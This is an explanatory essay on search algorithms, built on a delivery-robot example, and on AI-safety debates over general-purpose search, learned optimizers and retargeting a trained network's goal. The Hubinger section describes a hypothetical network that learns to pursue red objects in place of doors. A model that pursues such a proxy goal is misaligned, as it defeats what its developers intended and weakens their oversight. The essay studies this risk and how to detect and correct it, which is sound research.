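# What separates general-purpose search from limited search, and what a missing property costs

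## What a search procedure does

In computer science, a search procedure takes a problem and looks for an answer or plan that satisfies it. Satellite navigation searches for a route, and a chess program searches for a move. Most such programs handle only one kind of problem; a chess program, for example, can't plan a route. People seem able to plan for almost any goal they take up, including goals that nobody had a century ago. General-purpose search is this more flexible kind, which accepts a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. Limited search lacks at least one of the properties that make up this generality, for instance because it has a single built-in goal or never looks more than a few steps ahead.

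Both kinds work with the same basic parts, and a small example is enough to show them.

### A robot and a parcel

A building has two long parallel rows of rooms, numbered from west to east as N1 to N40 in the north row and S1 to S40 in the south row. A robot in N20 must fetch a parcel from N32. Every room has doors to its western neighbour, its eastern neighbour and the room opposite, except the four corner rooms, which have only two doors and are more than twelve steps from N20.

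David Poole and Alan Mackworth use a similar delivery robot in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023). In the standard vocabulary, a state is a situation described in enough detail to predict what each action will do and to tell whether the goal holds. For this errand, the state only needs to include which room the robot is in. If the robot also had to bring the parcel back to N20, where it started, the state would have to include whether it was holding the parcel. Otherwise, the starting state would be the same as the goal state.

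An action is a step that changes the state, which here means going through a door. The branching factor is the number of actions available in each state, which is three in this building. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The depth of a search is the number of steps it looks ahead. The goal specification defines what counts as success. In the simplest case, it is a true-or-false test that can be applied to any state, such as whether the robot is in N32.

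The robot opens no doors during the search. The search uses a world model, which represents the possible actions and their results. For the robot, this can be a table that lists, for each room and door, the room on the other side. Any such model leaves out details. Poole and Mackworth point out that theirs omits the battery level, the colour of the floor and whether the parcels are fragile, and that omitting a detail amounts to assuming it is irrelevant. If the battery runs flat after ten doors, the robot cannot complete a twelve-door plan, even if the plan reaches the goal according to the table.

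Evaluation is the judgement of how good or promising a candidate is. The true-or-false test treats every successful plan alike, so a plan that visits all eighty rooms on the way to the parcel passes just as the direct one does. The difference usually matters to somebody, and then each action gets a cost (one per door, say) and the procedure looks for a plan with a low total cost. This need not be the lowest possible, since a user may accept any plan within 10 per cent of the best. Evaluation can also apply to unfinished plans, and judging those takes most of the skill in search.

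### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Suppose first that the procedure has only the table of doors and the goal test. It can keep a list of unfinished plans. At each turn it takes one plan off the list and checks whether that plan ends at the parcel. If not, it adds to the list each plan that extends this one by one door. Search procedures of this kind differ mainly in which plan they take next.

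Breadth-first search takes the plan that has waited longest. From N20 it produces three plans of one door each, ending in N19, N21 and S20. It extends those into nine plans of two doors, then twenty-seven of three. Because it handles all shorter plans before longer ones, the first plan it finds that reaches the parcel uses the fewest doors possible. In this building, that plan is to go east twelve times.

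The number of plans the search goes through grows exponentially with their length. With branching factor b and depth d, there are bᵈ full-length plans, because each step multiplies the count by b. Three choices over twelve steps give 3¹², or 531,441 plans, and exactly one of them ends in N32. A computer that checks a million plans a second gets through these in about half a second. At twenty steps the same computer needs almost an hour, and at thirty steps about six and a half years. A larger branching factor also increases the count rapidly. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and 35¹² is more than 10¹⁸. Breadth-first search also has to store the unfinished plans, so its memory use grows at the same rate as its running time. Poole and Mackworth give this as the reason people seldom use it on large problems.

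Most of the 531,441 plans waste steps, for example by going west and then east again. Together they reach only 48 different rooms. A procedure that records which rooms it has already reached, and drops any later plan that arrives at one of them, has at most 48 rooms to examine within twelve steps. Poole and Mackworth call this multiple-path pruning. It works well here mainly because this errand has few states. If the robot had five parcels to deliver and could carry any number at once, a state would have to record the robot's room and, for each parcel, either its room or that the robot is carrying it. The same eighty rooms would then give 80 × 81⁵ states, about 279 billion.

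Depth-first search takes the newest plan, so it follows one line as far as it goes before trying another. It needs very little memory because on a line of k steps it keeps at most k × (b − 1) alternatives, or 24 for twelve steps and three doors. The result depends heavily on the order in which it tries the doors. If it starts at N20 and always tries west first, then the door opposite, then east, it goes west to N1, where the row ends. It then crosses to S1, returns to N1, and continues between those two rooms for ever. Poole and Mackworth's robot gets stuck in the same way between two neighbouring locations in its building.

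A rule against entering the same room twice within one plan fixes this. The robot's route then runs west to N1, crosses to S1, comes back east along the south row and zigzags between the rows until it reaches N32. The plan is correct, but it goes through 62 doors when 12 would have been enough.

A procedure is complete if it always finds a solution when one exists, given enough time and memory. Breadth-first search is complete as long as every state has a finite number of actions. Plain depth-first search is not complete, because it can loop between N1 and S1 for ever. The rule against repeated rooms makes it complete in any finite building, but in an infinite one it could still keep going west for ever and never reach the solution.

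Iterative deepening is a compromise that runs a depth-first search with a limit of one step, starts again with a limit of two, and so on. It finds a plan with the fewest doors and needs little memory, like depth-first search. Starting again repeats less work than one might expect. On the robot's problem, running every limit from one to twelve generates 1,195,722 plans, while a breadth-first search of all plans up to twelve doors generates 797,160. The difference is not larger because most of the plans have twelve doors, and only the last run generates those.

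Completeness is a weak guarantee in practice because it sets no limit on running time. In the worst case, the time a complete procedure needs grows exponentially with the length of the plans it explores. According to Poole and Mackworth, a complete procedure could avoid this only if P = NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Few computer scientists expect that to be true.

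### A* and the use of an estimate

Breadth-first and depth-first search don't use the parcel's location until a plan happens to end there. Anyone looking at the floor plan would start by going east. A heuristic is a rule or estimate that uses this sort of knowledge to steer search towards promising candidates, without guaranteeing the answer. For the robot, a natural heuristic is the straight-line distance to the parcel, measured in room-widths.

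Following the estimate alone is risky. A procedure that always extends the plan whose last room looks nearest to the goal can circle for ever among rooms that look near and lead nowhere. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced a procedure called A* that adds two numbers together. For a plan that ends in room n, the score is

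f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is the estimated cost of the remainder. A* always extends the plan with the lowest score.

From N20, the plan that goes east to N21 has a cost of 1 and an estimate of 11, for a total of 12. Going west to N19 gives 1 + 13 = 14, and crossing to S20 gives 1 plus the diagonal distance of about 12.04, or roughly 13.04. A* therefore extends the eastward plan. The next room east also scores 12 (two doors behind, ten to go), and every alternative scores more. After extending twelve plans, the procedure has found a route to the parcel.

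| Procedure | Plan it returns | Plans it extends before returning one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first | 12 doors | 265,720 or more |
| Breadth-first, dropping later routes to a room | 12 doors | 44 or more |
| Depth-first, west door first | none, it never stops | no limit |
| Depth-first, no room twice in a plan | 62 doors | 62 |
| A* with straight-line distance | 12 doors | 12 |

This case makes A* look good because the straight line happens to be the route. With a less reliable estimate, it makes mistakes and recovers from them. In a worked example from Poole and Mackworth, one location looks very close to the goal but is a dead end. A* goes there first, then returns to the plans it had put aside and finds the lowest-cost route, with a total cost of 11. It never looks beyond another location whose score was 12, so even a huge network behind that location would not have added any work.

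Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* returns a lowest-cost plan whenever one exists, provided that the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, each state has finitely many actions, and action costs do not shrink towards zero. Suppose A* were about to return a plan that costs more than the lowest-cost one. Some opening part of the lowest-cost plan would still be on the list, and its score could not exceed that plan's total cost, because the estimate is never too high. Its score would therefore be lower than that of the plan A* was about to return, so A* would have taken it first. Straight-line distance meets the condition on the estimate, since no route through the doors is shorter than the straight line.

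An estimate of zero everywhere also meets this condition. A procedure uses a zero estimate when it has no information about where the goal might be. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael observe that if all steps also have the same length, A* with a zero estimate is breadth-first search. So the gap between 12 and 265,720 in the table comes from the estimate and, for a blind search, from failing to notice repeated rooms. A programmer supplied that estimate, knowing that the doors join neighbouring rooms. It is harder to explain how a procedure could get an estimate for a problem that nobody has prepared for it.

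The robot example is simple, but practical problems can have the same form. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael list telephone routing, circuit board layout and theorem proving among the problems that can be solved by finding a path through a graph, a set of points with links between them. In a proof, for example, the states can be sets of statements established so far and the actions can be rules of inference.

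### Where the question comes from

In all of these cases a programmer wrote the procedure and can point to the line of code that holds the goal. With a neural network, nobody writes down the method it uses to produce its outputs. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical parameters until those outputs score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked whether that method could itself be a search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score high on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching.

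They asked because they were concerned about safety. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. A network that searches for ways to reach doors and one that searches for ways to reach red things would perform equally well in training. But if the mazes had blue doors and red objects that were not doors, the second network would plan competently to reach the red objects instead of the doors. They did not claim that the systems of 2019 posed this danger, and they left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

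*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, discusses how to recognise such a search inside a network. It treats A* as a clear case of search, finds the wider concept surprisingly hard to define, and singles out general-purpose search of the human kind as the most worrying. Some of its readers then disagreed about whether a language model (a network that generates text) would work about as well if its internal procedure fell just short of general-purpose search, or whether the missing properties would matter a great deal. The properties in question are how wide a range of goals a procedure accepts, how well its evaluation fits the problem, how far ahead it can look, which domains it works in, and how efficiently it handles unfamiliar problems.

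## How general-purpose search has been defined

Nearly everyone who writes on the subject counts A* as search, but they disagree about procedures that share only some of its features. Between 2019 and 2022, several people working on AI safety proposed definitions that classify these procedures differently. One defined search by its inputs and outputs, and the others defined it by the process that connects them.

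### Goals in, plans out

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a broad class of goals and returns plans for them. Because the goal is an input, such a process is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when only the goal specification changes. Wentworth starts with the example of a man he knows whose job, within a couple of years, had included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and moderating online debates. The man did most of his tasks only once, and did them decently.

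Wentworth's definition doesn't specify how the search works internally. It uses consequences only to check the result, by working out what the returned plan would lead to and comparing that with the goal. It covers only planning, and leaves out other parts of problem solving such as gathering information, building a world model, carrying out the plan and noticing when it needs to change. Wentworth asks for success on a broad range of problems, ideally in some realistic environment. He doesn't require success on every problem, which he notes would be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can quickly check.

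### Selection and control

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates multiple candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. Depth-first search is near the high end of this scale, and a thermostat is at the low end because it goes straight from a temperature reading to switching the heating on or off.

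Vendrov's central examples of search are A* and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and repeats. On realistic problems this means evaluating millions of candidate settings. Vendrov would not consider five steps of gradient descent through a space of a billion parameters very search-like, because most of the solution would come from whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal.

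Vendrov equates his notion with what Abram Demski calls selection in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can produce any candidate in its space and gets direct feedback on each one. Trying one candidate does not make the next any better or worse, and only the final output matters. Demski contrasts this with control. His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers using its sensors and cannot go back to try a different approach. In control, each decision affects both the outcome and the remaining options. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, compares the missile with a device that can teleport to any point in space and back, which someone could use to find the target by selection.

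Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program has to play each game once, move by move, so from the outside it is a controller. Before each move, it examines many possible moves in its model of the game, which is selection. According to Demski, the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The parcel robot also selects a plan, using its table of doors, and then has one chance to walk the route.

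A search procedure has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, and it cannot recover the time it spends on a bad choice. Demski regards this as a control problem. On that view, the rule A* uses to pick the next plan to extend is a small controller inside a selection process.

Demski says he has no formal statement of the distinction between selection and control, and he finds counterexamples to the obvious ones. In his view, selection does not require perfect feedback on each candidate, because neural network training often works with noisy feedback and chess programs with rough estimates, and he considers both to be selection. Nor is it enough that earlier choices do not affect later ones, since that also holds for a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Demski calls this control because every pull wins or loses real money. The version he likes best is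 that only the end result matters in selection, while every step on the way matters in control, but he gives natural selection as a counterexample. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, in which case a chess program fits both descriptions and there is no answer to which one it really is.

### An objective inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer more strictly, requiring both a search through possible outputs or plans and an explicit objective inside the system. Demski describes a missile that tracks its target with a simple world model and steers by a formula. It has an objective and reasons about how to achieve it, but it is not an optimizer in this sense because it never compares options. Demski thinks the definition leaves out too much, such as plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without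 any apparent stored target.

Hubinger and colleagues looked at a system's internal workings because any behaviour can be described as maximising some objective. For any system, one can write down an objective that equals 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a brick gets a perfect score on such an objective, so the score doesn't help distinguish systems that optimise from those that don't.

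In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger gave another reason for defining an optimizer by its internal structure. One network might search for outputs that meet an objective, while another applies rules of thumb. The two could produce identical outputs throughout training and then behave very differently in new situations, and only their internal structure can explain the difference. Hubinger also wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. He thought this depends partly on how simple an optimizer is, which is hard to judge without describing its internal structure.

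Definitions of optimization based on behaviour are not easy to apply to internal computation. *Searching for Search* quotes Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as a physical process that predictably moves part of the world towards a small set of target configurations, from many starting points and despite disturbances. Something similar happens inside an image classifier, which reduces each of a huge variety of pictures, layer by layer, to a single label, but this does not seem to be the kind of optimization that worries safety researchers.

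### Making proposals and weighing them

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut called the input-output definition slightly too general. He prefers to reserve "search" for procedures that make proposals and then weigh them. His example is least squares, which fits a line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. A formula that involves inverting a matrix gives the best line directly. Sourbut calls this formula a powerful heuristic and does not count it as search.

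In Sourbut's account, a person who uses the formula may still be searching. The person notices what kind of problem it is, remembers the formula, judges that it will work and applies it. Although the person considers only one proposal and accepts it at once, this counts as search because they could have rejected it and looked for something else, for example if the problem had too many dimensions for the inversion to be practical. Vendrov, by contrast, considers a process with a single candidate hardly search at all.

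### Babble and prune, and search over constraints

Wentworth wrote his essay after discovering that people meant very different things by "search". Many pictured what he calls babble and prune, which means generating whole candidate solutions, discarding the unpromising ones and repeating. They rightly thought this was inefficient, so they concluded that training was unlikely to produce search. Wentworth replies that people mostly don't plan this way.

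He gives the example of planning a trip to the grocery store. The planner has a full calendar and about a dozen stores to choose from. Free time is scarce and stores are plentiful, so it makes sense to choose the time first and the store later. Frozen food has to get home quickly, which favours a slot at the end of the day. The planner then picks a store close to wherever they will be, and never thinks about details such as space in the car boot.

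Suppose the week has 40 half-hour slots, and there are 12 stores with 5 routes to each. That gives 40 × 12 × 5 = 2,400 complete trips. A planner who picks the slot, then the store, then the route looks at no more than 40 + 12 + 5 = 57 items. This only works if earlier choices rarely leave the planner without a good option later. If each store opened for just a few of the slots, the planner might have to go back and choose another time.

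*Searching for Search* measures this kind of narrowing in bits, where finding one solution among 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits. Picking one trip out of 2,400 takes about 11.2 bits. Choosing the slot accounts for 5.3 of those bits, the store for 3.6 and the route for 2.3. The planner makes all three choices without comparing two complete trips, so a researcher who looks inside a neural network for complete candidate solutions might miss a search that works on constraints.

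Wentworth also distinguishes A* from babble and prune. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, A* finds routes to places along the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, instead of generating many complete routes and comparing them. A commenter, TurnTrout, suggested the name "general-purpose planning" because "search" brings algorithms like A* to mind. Wentworth replied that he wanted people to think of those algorithms.

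Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether the babbling was still happening, only hidden, since something has to go through the list of stores to find those that satisfy the constraint. Wentworth agreed that babbling is fine for small subproblems. He said it becomes hopeless as a problem gains dimensions, so most of the work is breaking the big problem into small ones. The numbers above fit his answer. Looking through 57 items is still enumeration, but there are so few to check because the problem was split into three parts.

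### Six test cases

Two more procedures help distinguish the definitions. A lookup table stores an answer for each question and returns it on request. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves sets of linear equations by adding and subtracting multiples of them until each unknown stands alone. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, it subtracts the first equation from the second to get −2y = −6. This gives y = 3 and then x = 7, without trying out any values.

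| Procedure | Wentworth: broad class of goals in, plan out | Vendrov: many candidates evaluated | Hubinger and colleagues: search space and explicit objective | Sourbut: proposals made and weighed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | No, unless it covers a broad class | No | No | No |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No, if linear equations are too narrow a class | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
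| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in its plain form |
| A* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopping trip planned by constraints | Yes | Barely | Yes, if parts of plans count as a search space | Yes |

Some of these verdicts come from the writers themselves. Vendrov assesses gradient descent, A*, the thermostat and Gauss-Jordan elimination, and describes human problem solving in general as "not very search-like", because people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. Hubinger and colleagues include learning and planning algorithms, and regard human brains as optimizers. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and a few are debatable.

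Everyone agrees that A* is general-purpose search and that a thermostat is not. A thermostat has an explicit target temperature, but it doesn't compare options or return a plan.

The definitions differ on gradient descent more than the row of answers suggests. Vendrov counts it because it goes through so many candidates. Wentworth counts it because it accepts a very broad class of objectives, and he thinks almost none of its work comes from evaluating consequences directly. Plain gradient descent fails Sourbut's definition because each step computes one update and applies it without any judgement, but a version that tried several step sizes and kept the best would pass.

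The shopping trip is the most important case for defining "general-purpose". Wentworth uses it to model how people plan for all sorts of goals, but by Vendrov's measure it barely counts as search.

### How broad is a broad class?

Vendrov objected that Wentworth's description fits any optimization process, including Gauss-Jordan elimination. Another reader thought it would include lookup tables and, as far as they could tell, every way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods made for only a few problems. He wrote that search is about general problem solving, and he believed AI researchers had historically used the word this way.

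This answer depends almost entirely on the word "broad". Without it, the requirement to return a plan would still exclude the thermostat, but a lookup table with good answers would qualify, and so would Gauss-Jordan elimination if a list of values can count as a plan.

The number of problems in a class does not measure how broad the class is. The building with the parcel has 80 rooms, so there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 pairs of a start and a different destination. A table with a shortest route for each pair would solve all 6,320 problems as well as A* does. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves infinitely many sets of equations, so by this count it would be the more general procedure, even though all its problems have the same form.

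A definition can exclude the table by requiring a general procedure to be far shorter than a list of its answers. With five parcels to deliver, the building has about 279 billion states, so a table that gives the best next step from each state needs about 279 billion entries for a single goal. The program for A* remains about as short as before. But this requirement doesn't exclude Gauss-Jordan elimination, which is also very short.

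A better measure would begin with a language for stating goals and a set of environments. In the building, the language might include "be in N32", "visit every room in the south row" and "bring the parcel back to N20 without entering S25". The table of routes directly covers only the first goal. Breadth-first search can handle all three if its states record enough detail to test each goal. Gauss-Jordan elimination can handle a goal only if somebody first translates it into linear equations.

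Breadth then becomes a number. Give each goal g in each environment e a weight w(g, e), with all the weights adding up to 1. Let s(g, e) be 1 if the procedure returns a good enough plan within a time limit, and 0 if it does not. The breadth of the procedure is

B = Σ w(g, e) × s(g, e)

summed over all pairs of a goal and an environment. A procedure that always succeeds scores 1. The score depends on the weights, the time limit and the standard for a good enough plan, so two people can disagree about a procedure's generality while agreeing on everything it does. Wentworth's phrase about a realistic environment suggests giving most of the weight to problems that people actually meet, and little to puzzles designed to be hard. He doesn't set the weights, or say how high a score would have to be. On this measure generality comes in degrees, and any line between "limited" and "general-purpose"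 is a convention.

### Two separate questions

The definitions from Vendrov, Sourbut, and Hubinger and colleagues concern how search-like a computation is internally, while Wentworth's concerns how wide a range of problems it handles.

A procedure can be very search-like without being general. Vendrov notes that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games, considers tens of thousands of positions before it chooses a move, but it can't plan a trip to the grocery store. A shopper planning that trip compares far fewer possibilities and can use the same approach to plan a meeting or a holiday. Neither search-likeness nor generality is a measure of skill at a particular task. Vendrov considers AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, superhuman, but thinks it very unlikely that it evaluates many possibilities before acting.

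Improving a procedure can even raise one score while lowering the other. On the parcel errand, A* extended far fewer plans than breadth-first search, so the better estimate made the procedure much less search-like by Vendrov's count of candidates. Yet if similarly good estimates were available for other errands, A* would finish more of them within a time limit, which would increase its breadth. Vendrov recognises that, in the extreme case, an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad action and would be the same as optimal control.

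Part of the argument between Vendrov and Wentworth came from mixing these questions. Vendrov had argued about the inside of the procedure: training is unlikely to favour search, because evaluating candidates uses computation that a network could put into a better direct method. Wentworth replied that the case for expecting learned optimization rests on general problem solving, which need not involve listing many candidates. The disagreement was also partly substantive. After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov wrote that it had moved him substantially towards expecting trained networks to contain algorithms like A*, despite the computation they require.

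## Accepting any goal

The A* program that planned the robot's route to N32 can plan a route to N8 without any change to its code, because the goal is an input, separate from the method for reaching it. The user changes only the destination, and the program finds a route through twelve doors to the west instead of twelve to the east.

A programmer could also build the goal into the procedure. For the parcel in N32, 80 rules would be enough, one for each room: in N20 go east, in S32 cross to N32, in N35 go west, and so on. A rule or set of rules that gives an action for every state is called a policy. This policy brings the robot to N32 from any room without searching, but the destination isn't stored in any single rule. Sending the robot to N8 instead means rewriting 50 of the 80 rules, those for rooms 8 to 32 in both rows.

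A neural network trained to reach one kind of target is also a policy. But a designer can train a network on many goals, specifying which one to pursue each time, and it will then accept the kinds of goals it was trained on and perhaps some others. A* also has limits, since its goal entry holds a single room and can't express "visit every room in the south row", so retargetability is a matter of degree.

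### Searches within a search

Wentworth argues that even a system with only one final goal has a use for a search that accepts other goals, because solving a large problem usually involves solving smaller ones. On the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, each leg is a route-finding problem with its own start and end. The same search can plan every leg, including the one to Sacramento, as long as Seattle isn't built in as its destination.

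Wentworth expects training to produce general-purpose search because he expects it to favour compact methods, and one search that a system can reuse for every subproblem takes up less space than a separate method for each. This is a plausibility argument, and it depends on how much a system gains by dividing its problems into subproblems.

On the parcel errand, the undivided search covers 531,441 plans. Suppose the procedure is given two points on a good route, N24 after four doors and N28 after eight. It can then run three searches of four steps each, from N20 to N24, from N24 to N28 and from N28 to N32. Each covers 3⁴ = 81 plans, for a total of 243.

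Usually nobody knows the stopping points in advance. Suppose the procedure has ten candidate rooms for each stop. The first could be any of N22 to N26 or S22 to S26, and the second any of N26 to N30 or S26 to S30. There are 10 legs from the start to the first stop, 10 × 10 = 100 between the stops, and 10 from the second stop to the parcel. At 81 plans per leg, these 120 legs require 9,720 plans, still about 55 times fewer than the undivided search.

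| What the procedure knows about the two stops | Legs to search | Plans to go through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It uses no stops | 1 | 531,441 |
| Both rooms | 3 | 243 |
| Ten candidates for each | 120 | 9,720 |
| Nothing, so all eighty rooms are candidates for each | 6,560 | 531,360 |

The last row shows how much of the saving comes from knowing where to stop. With all eighty rooms as candidates, dividing the errand saves only 81 plans out of more than half a million. In general, with branching factor b, depth d, two stops and m candidates for each, the count is (2m + m²) × b^(d/3), compared with bᵈ without stops. The exponent is a third as large, and on long errands that reduction outweighs almost any number of candidates. At thirty steps, even with eighty candidates for each stop, there would be about 387 million plans instead of 206 trillion.

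These figures assume that the legs have equal length and that at least one good route passes through a candidate room at the right moment. They also assume that the procedure goes through every plan without dropping repeated rooms. If it dropped them, stops would hardly help on so small a map. The procedure also searches each leg separately, although a single search from a room could test all ten destinations at once, which would reduce 9,720 plans to 21 × 81 = 1,701.

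### When subgoals interfere

The arithmetic also assumes that the robot's route on one leg doesn't affect the next. Suppose the robot must bring the parcel back to N20, and every door locks permanently behind it. If the robot goes out along the north row, it can return along the south row. It could also reach the parcel by going east to N26, crossing to S26, continuing to S32 and crossing to N32. This route takes only two more doors, but it traps the robot. On the way back, the robot can get no further west than N26, because the other two doors there have locked.

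A search for the outward leg alone could return either route, since both reach the parcel. To be sure of getting home, the procedure has to consider the return journey from each situation the outward leg could end in. If the legs are independent, their plan counts add, so three legs require checking 81 + 81 + 81 = 243 plans. If all 81 plans for a leg could lead to usable but different situations, the counts multiply instead, giving 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 again.

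Shared resources cause the same trouble. A battery that lasts for ten doors is enough for any one of the four-door legs, but not for all three.

One remedy is to make the subgoal more demanding, such as "reach N32 without using the south row". The legs then become independent again, but the search must accept goals with conditions attached. A procedure that accepts only a destination can't use this remedy. So even for a single final errand, accepting a wider range of goals can greatly reduce the computation a search needs.

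### Redirecting a maze-solving network

Nobody has written down where a trained network holds its goal, or whether any one part holds it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find a part that holds the goal and change it. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to move through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step, it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays still. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

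When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. Using three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes split, they predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The team concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze.

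The researchers then looked at the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. About halfway through, this network has 32,768 of them, arranged as 128 grids of 16 by 16. In eleven of the grids, high values appeared at the spot that matched the cheese's position.

To test whether the network used these values, the team replaced them with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the square where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The eleven grids therefore affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

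In one test, they set a single activation in one grid to a high value and left the other 32,767 unchanged. Without any retraining, the network then often moved to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

To measure this, the team removed the cheese and aimed the network at each square in turn. For each shortest path, they calculated the geometric mean probability of the correct move, which is the single probability that would give the same product if it applied at every step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven, compared with 0.2 for a policy that moved at random. These figures are per-step probabilities, not the share of runs that reached the target. At 0.695 per step, the network would walk a ten-step path without deviating only about 2.6 per cent of the time, although it could still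 arrive after a detour.

The edits worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

So the network has something like a goal entry, though a narrow and imperfect one. The edit can move the target, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could make the network visit every dead end or stay away from the corner. It also isn't clear that the edited values represent a goal. They may record where the cheese is, while the tendency to approach cheese is located elsewhere in the network. Changing them would then be like moving the parcel on the robot's map, which redirects the robot without changing its instructions to fetch the parcel. This distinction doesn't matter to an observer who only wants the network to walk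 somewhere else, but it does matter to someone who wants to give it a new kind of task.

### Later experiments on steering

Researchers have since used similar edits, known as activation steering, on many other networks. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined what we can conclude from a successful edit. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. A model that computes from this record should apply the next move to the altered state.

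In the main model, this happened in 80 per cent of cases on one version of the task and 91 per cent on another, compared with about 2 per cent for control edits elsewhere in the activations. When the researchers gave the model a different next move, its answer changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state the model could work from and not just an answer.

A common steering method then produced the desired next state in 64 per cent of cases on the first version. Judged by behaviour alone, it had done much the same thing. But at most about 13 per cent of the edit's energy (squared length) fell in the part of the activations where the researchers had found the record. They do not rule out that later layers turn the edit into a change of the record, but their result means that when a network reaches a new target, this is weak evidence that somebody has rewritten its goal.

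Shih and colleagues studied states in language models, but their reasoning helps in weighing the maze results. The single high value was an artificial edit, and the maze researchers chose its size by trying several. The replacement test used values the network had produced in other mazes, so it is better evidence that the network normally uses the contents of those grids.

Some recent work on steering changes how a network pursues its goal without changing the goal. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) takes a policy trained to cross a small grid to a fixed square and edits its activations to make it favor one of two routes there. *RoboIRS* (2026) applies the idea to robots. It compares a robot network's activations in successful and failed attempts at a task, then adds the difference while the robot works. This is meant to make success at that task more likely. Neither paper tests whether a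 network would accept a new destination, let alone a new kind of goal.

### The argument over retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, written before his essay on general-purpose search, Wentworth proposed using retargetability to make an AI system pursue the goal its developers want. The developers would look inside the system for its search process and for its own concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends. Then they would connect the two, which he called "just retarget the search". The plan assumes that training produces a retargetable search and that the system's concepts resemble human ones. Wentworth did not think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, and it leaves open which target to choose.

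Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected the assumption about search to be false for the systems that matter. He also argued that even in a system that runs A*, changing the goal is not enough, because the estimate that guides the search has to change too.

Estimates left over from an old goal can be worse than none. Suppose someone changes the robot's destination from N32 to N8 but keeps a stored table of distances to N32. A* then explores eastwards first and, even if it drops repeated rooms, extends plans from 64 rooms before it reaches N8. With the right estimates it would need 12, and breadth-first search, which uses no estimates, could do it with 44.

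Wentworth replied that a system can generate its estimates from the problem. Straight-line distance, for instance, is how long the shortest route would be without the walls, and the same formula works for any start and destination. A robot that used the formula instead of a stored table would adjust to N8 automatically. The success of retargeting would then depend on whether a trained system contains general methods like this or estimates that suit only its usual goal.

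Another commenter thought the second more likely, because specialised estimates are much faster. The example was the chess program Stockfish. Its search could accept a goal such as having as many pawns as possible, but would pursue it badly, because its evaluation of positions and its stored endgames are designed only for winning. (A player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any, so a better version of the goal would be to keep as many as possible until the end.)

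Shah and Wentworth also found that they had been imagining different systems. In one that Shah described, a larger system works out useful subgoals, passes each to a search subroutine and carries out the plan it returns. In the other, the whole system is a single search with one goal. It translates each observation into a state of its world model, plans from that state and takes the plan's first action.

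Shah doubted that the single search would be general-purpose, because it only ever has one goal and training could fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth said he had in mind roughly a search subroutine. That puzzled Shah, because in such a system something outside the search decides what to search for. He asked why training wouldn't have already replaced that part with a fixed target, if developers could do so without crippling the system.

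Wentworth answered that developers should replace only the outermost goal. The search would still call itself on subproblems and set the targets for those, as the robot's planner does with its legs. Shah accepted this as a plausible design for a trained system and withdrew his efficiency objection to it. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor part.

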